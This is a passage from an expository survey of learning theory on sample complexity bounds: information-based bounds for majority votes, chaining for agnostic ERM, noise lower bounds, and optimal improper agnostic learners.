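Voting also reduces the information that a learner's errors contain about its training data. Suppose 2m labelled points are fixed in m pairs, and a fair coin flip for each pair determines which point is used for training. The *evaluated conditional mutual information* is the number of bits that the learner's errors on all 2m points give about the coin flips. Up to constant factors, the expected true error is at most the expected training error plus this information divided by m.

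An ERM has no training errors in the realizable setting. Its errors on the 2m points can form at most Π(2m) different lists, so the information is at most log Π(2m), which is of order d·log m. This is the same logarithm as in the union bound over labelings. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, construct a learner whose information is only of order d. It shuffles the data, splits them into five parts, trains on each part a learner with expected error of order d/m, and takes a majority vote.

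The learner uses five parts because the classifier trained on the part that contains a given pair may depend strongly on that pair's coin. If the vote is wrong on a point of the pair, at least two of the other four classifiers are wrong. As in the majority of three, the probability of a joint mistake is a square, which is small enough to remove log m. Earlier work showed that no proper learner can do this for every class. Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou conjectured in 2020 that a learner can limit the information in the output hypothesis itself to order d, but this is still open.

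### Chaining

For agnostic ERM, a single union bound over labelings gives a sample size containing k·log(k/ε). *Chaining* removes ε from the logarithm by using the fact that similar hypotheses have similar empirical errors.

A variant of the second-sample argument gives each of the m sample points a random sign, +1 or −1. Each labeling that the class produces then has a sum, which is the total of the signs on the points it gets wrong. The expected largest gap between true and empirical error is at most 2/m times the expected largest absolute value of these sums. One sum is typically of order √m, and a union bound over all C·m^k labelings bounds the largest by order √(m·(log C + k·log m)). The union bound treats the sums as unrelated, but if two labelings differ on a fraction u of the points, their sums differ only by the signs of those um points, which typically add up to about √(um).

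To use this, we first bound the number of labelings that are clearly different. Let N(u) be the largest number of labelings that pairwise differ on more than a fraction u of the m points. Draw t of the points at random, with replacement. Two of these labelings agree on all t points with probability at most (1 − u)^t ≤ e^(−ut). There are fewer than N(u)²/2 pairs, so if t is at least 2·ln N(u)/u, some choice of t points distinguishes all the labelings. Hence N(u) ≤ Π(t) ≤ C·t^k. With L = log N(u) ≥ 1, we can take t ≤ 3L/u, which gives

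L ≤ log C + k·log(3/u) + k·log L.

The self-bounding lemma then yields

log N(u) ≤ 2·log C + 2k·log(3/u) + 4k·log 4k,

which is O(k·log(k/u) + log C) for small u. The bound does not depend on m. Every labeling also lies within distance u of one of the N(u) chosen ones, since otherwise we could add it to them.

Now approximate each labeling at the scales u = 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, until the approximation is exact. Its sum is the sum for the coarsest approximation plus the changes from each approximation to the next. At scale u, a change involves at most 5um points, and there are at most N(u)² different changes. A union bound over these changes alone shows that the largest is of order √(um·log N(u)). For u = 4^(−j), this is

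√m · 2^(−j) · √(log C + k·log 4k + k·j),

up to a constant. The factor 2^(−j) falls much faster than the square root grows, so the total over all scales is of order √(m·(log C + k·log 4k)).

The same total can be written as an integral. With w = √u, it is of order √m times

∫₀¹ √(log N(w²)) dw ≤ √(2·log C + 2k·log 3 + 4k·log 4k) + √(4k)·∫₀¹ √(log(1/w)) dw.

The last integral is finite, about 1.06. A single union bound instead uses √(k·log m), the value at the finest scale, over the whole range from 0 to 1.

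Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/m. By a standard concentration inequality, the gap therefore exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ. For k ≥ 2, every ERM thus succeeds with

O((k·log k + log C + log(1/δ))/ε²)

examples.

Haussler's packing lemma, combined with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, gives a better count in terms of the VC dimension, with log N(u) of order d·log(4e/u) and no d·log d term. Chaining then gives the bound (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Ben-David and colleagues credit this bound to Michel Talagrand's 1994 work. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) derives the corresponding bound on expected error from the packing lemma. Because d is at most of order log C + k·log 4k, the bound exceeds the one from C and k by at most a constant factor. For disks and other classes with d = k, it also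 removes the factor log k.

Here too the improvement is in the order of growth. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* derives an explicit constant for the chaining bound, which implies that 3,600·d/ε² examples are enough to bring the expected excess error down to ε. For d = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is 1.44 million examples, while the single union bound guarantees the same excess error with 99% confidence after about 178,000. With this constant, chaining gives the better bound only when m is more than about 10^48 times d.

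### Why noise makes ERM optimal

In the agnostic setting, no learner can avoid the term d/ε². The proof uses d points that the class shatters, each with probability 1/d. Each point has a preferred label, which appears with probability 1/2 plus a small multiple of ε. A learner with excess error below ε has to identify most of the preferred labels. Detecting a bias of order ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples of each point, and so d/ε² in total. ERM chooses the more frequent label at each point, and no other method can do much better. For the log(1/δ) term, Zhang puts all the probability on a single point, and the learner must determine the direction of its label's bias with confidence 1 − δ.

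In the realizable case, one example of a point reveals its label, so the learner doesn't need repeated examples to determine it. The learner still needs enough examples to exclude the many hypotheses that differ from the true rule on a region of probability about ε. There can be on the order of (1/ε)^d of them, which gives the term d·log(1/ε)/ε. The same hypotheses exist in the agnostic case, but they differ on so few points that they contribute little to the chaining sum. At ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε)/ε is about 460, while 1/ε² is 10,000.

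This can happen even when the labels are deterministic. If two hypotheses disagree at a very large number of points, we can fix the labels of those points in advance by slightly biased coin flips. Almost no point then appears twice in the sample, so the learner cannot distinguish the fixed labels from noise. Ben-David and colleagues define the *diameter* K of a class as the largest number of points at which two of its hypotheses disagree. When K is infinite, every learner still needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples, even with deterministic labels.

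For finite K, a learner can memorise the labels it has seen, so only the labels of unseen points remain uncertain. Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner proved in 2014 that K/ε examples then suffice, up to logarithmic factors. The 2026 paper combines memorisation with an ERM and reduces the factor K to K^(1/3) for fixed d and δ, which is optimal for some classes up to logarithms. Thresholds on the real line have infinite diameter, while the class of single points has diameter 2. Single points are therefore easier to learn than thresholds when deterministic labels come from outside the class. In the realizable setting, however, only single points, of the two, have an ERM that needs the log(1/ε) factor.

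### When the best error is small but not zero

Let τ be the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that the excess error of every ERM is at most of order

√(τ·(d·ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d·ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m.

The lower bound for all learners has the same form without the factors ln(1/τ) and ln(m/d). When τ is a constant, the first term dominates and ln(1/τ) is also a constant, so ERM is optimal. When τ = 0, the first term vanishes and the setting is realizable. In between, ERM can need ln(1/τ) times as many examples as necessary to reach a given excess error. This factor is 4.6 for τ = 1% and 9.2 for τ = 0.01%.

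Hanneke and his co-authors prove that, for some classes, no proper learner can avoid this factor as long as τ is not too close to 0. They use about d/τ points whose label is always 1, and the class of hypotheses that label exactly d of them 0. Each hypothesis is wrong on its d points, which together have probability about τ. If d of the points are slightly less probable than the rest, the best hypothesis labels those 0. But among about d/τ points, some of the others will by chance appear just as rarely in the sample, which produces the ln(1/τ) factor. An improper learner can label every point 1 and make no errors.

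The 2024 paper also gives an improper learner that avoids the factor ln(1/τ). It searches for two nearly optimal hypotheses that often disagree. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so much of their total error lies in that region and the best error elsewhere is lower than τ. The learner repeats the search where they agree, then trains separate ERMs for the regions of agreement and disagreement. Its error bound has an extra factor of ln⁵(m/d) in the second term, so the learner is not optimal for very small τ.

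*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* removes that factor as well, using a one-inclusion graph on all 2^n labelings of n points instead of only those in the class. For a labeling v and a point x, train an ERM on the labels that v gives to a random half of the other points, and let w be the probability that it disagrees with v at x. Changing the label of x does not affect this ERM, so the values of w for the two ends of an edge add up to exactly 1. They therefore divide each edge between its ends, and Hall's theorem turns such a division into a choice of directions. If the best hypothesis in the class differs from v at r points, at most

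r + 120·√(d·r) + 7202·d

edges point away from v. The coefficient of r has to be 1, because any larger coefficient would multiply τ itself. An earlier construction by Philip Long had a coefficient of 15.

As in the realizable case, averaging over predictors trained on initial parts of the sample gives high confidence. But a majority vote can double the average error, which is harmless only when τ is close to zero, so the learner chooses the cutoff for the vote by ERM on a separate set of examples. The classifiers produced by different cutoffs are nested like thresholds, so this step adds no logarithm of the sample size. The final learner is deterministic, does not need to know τ or δ, and generally outputs a function outside the class. The constant in its error bound is 2·10⁸, and the graph is far too large to construct for realistic samples.
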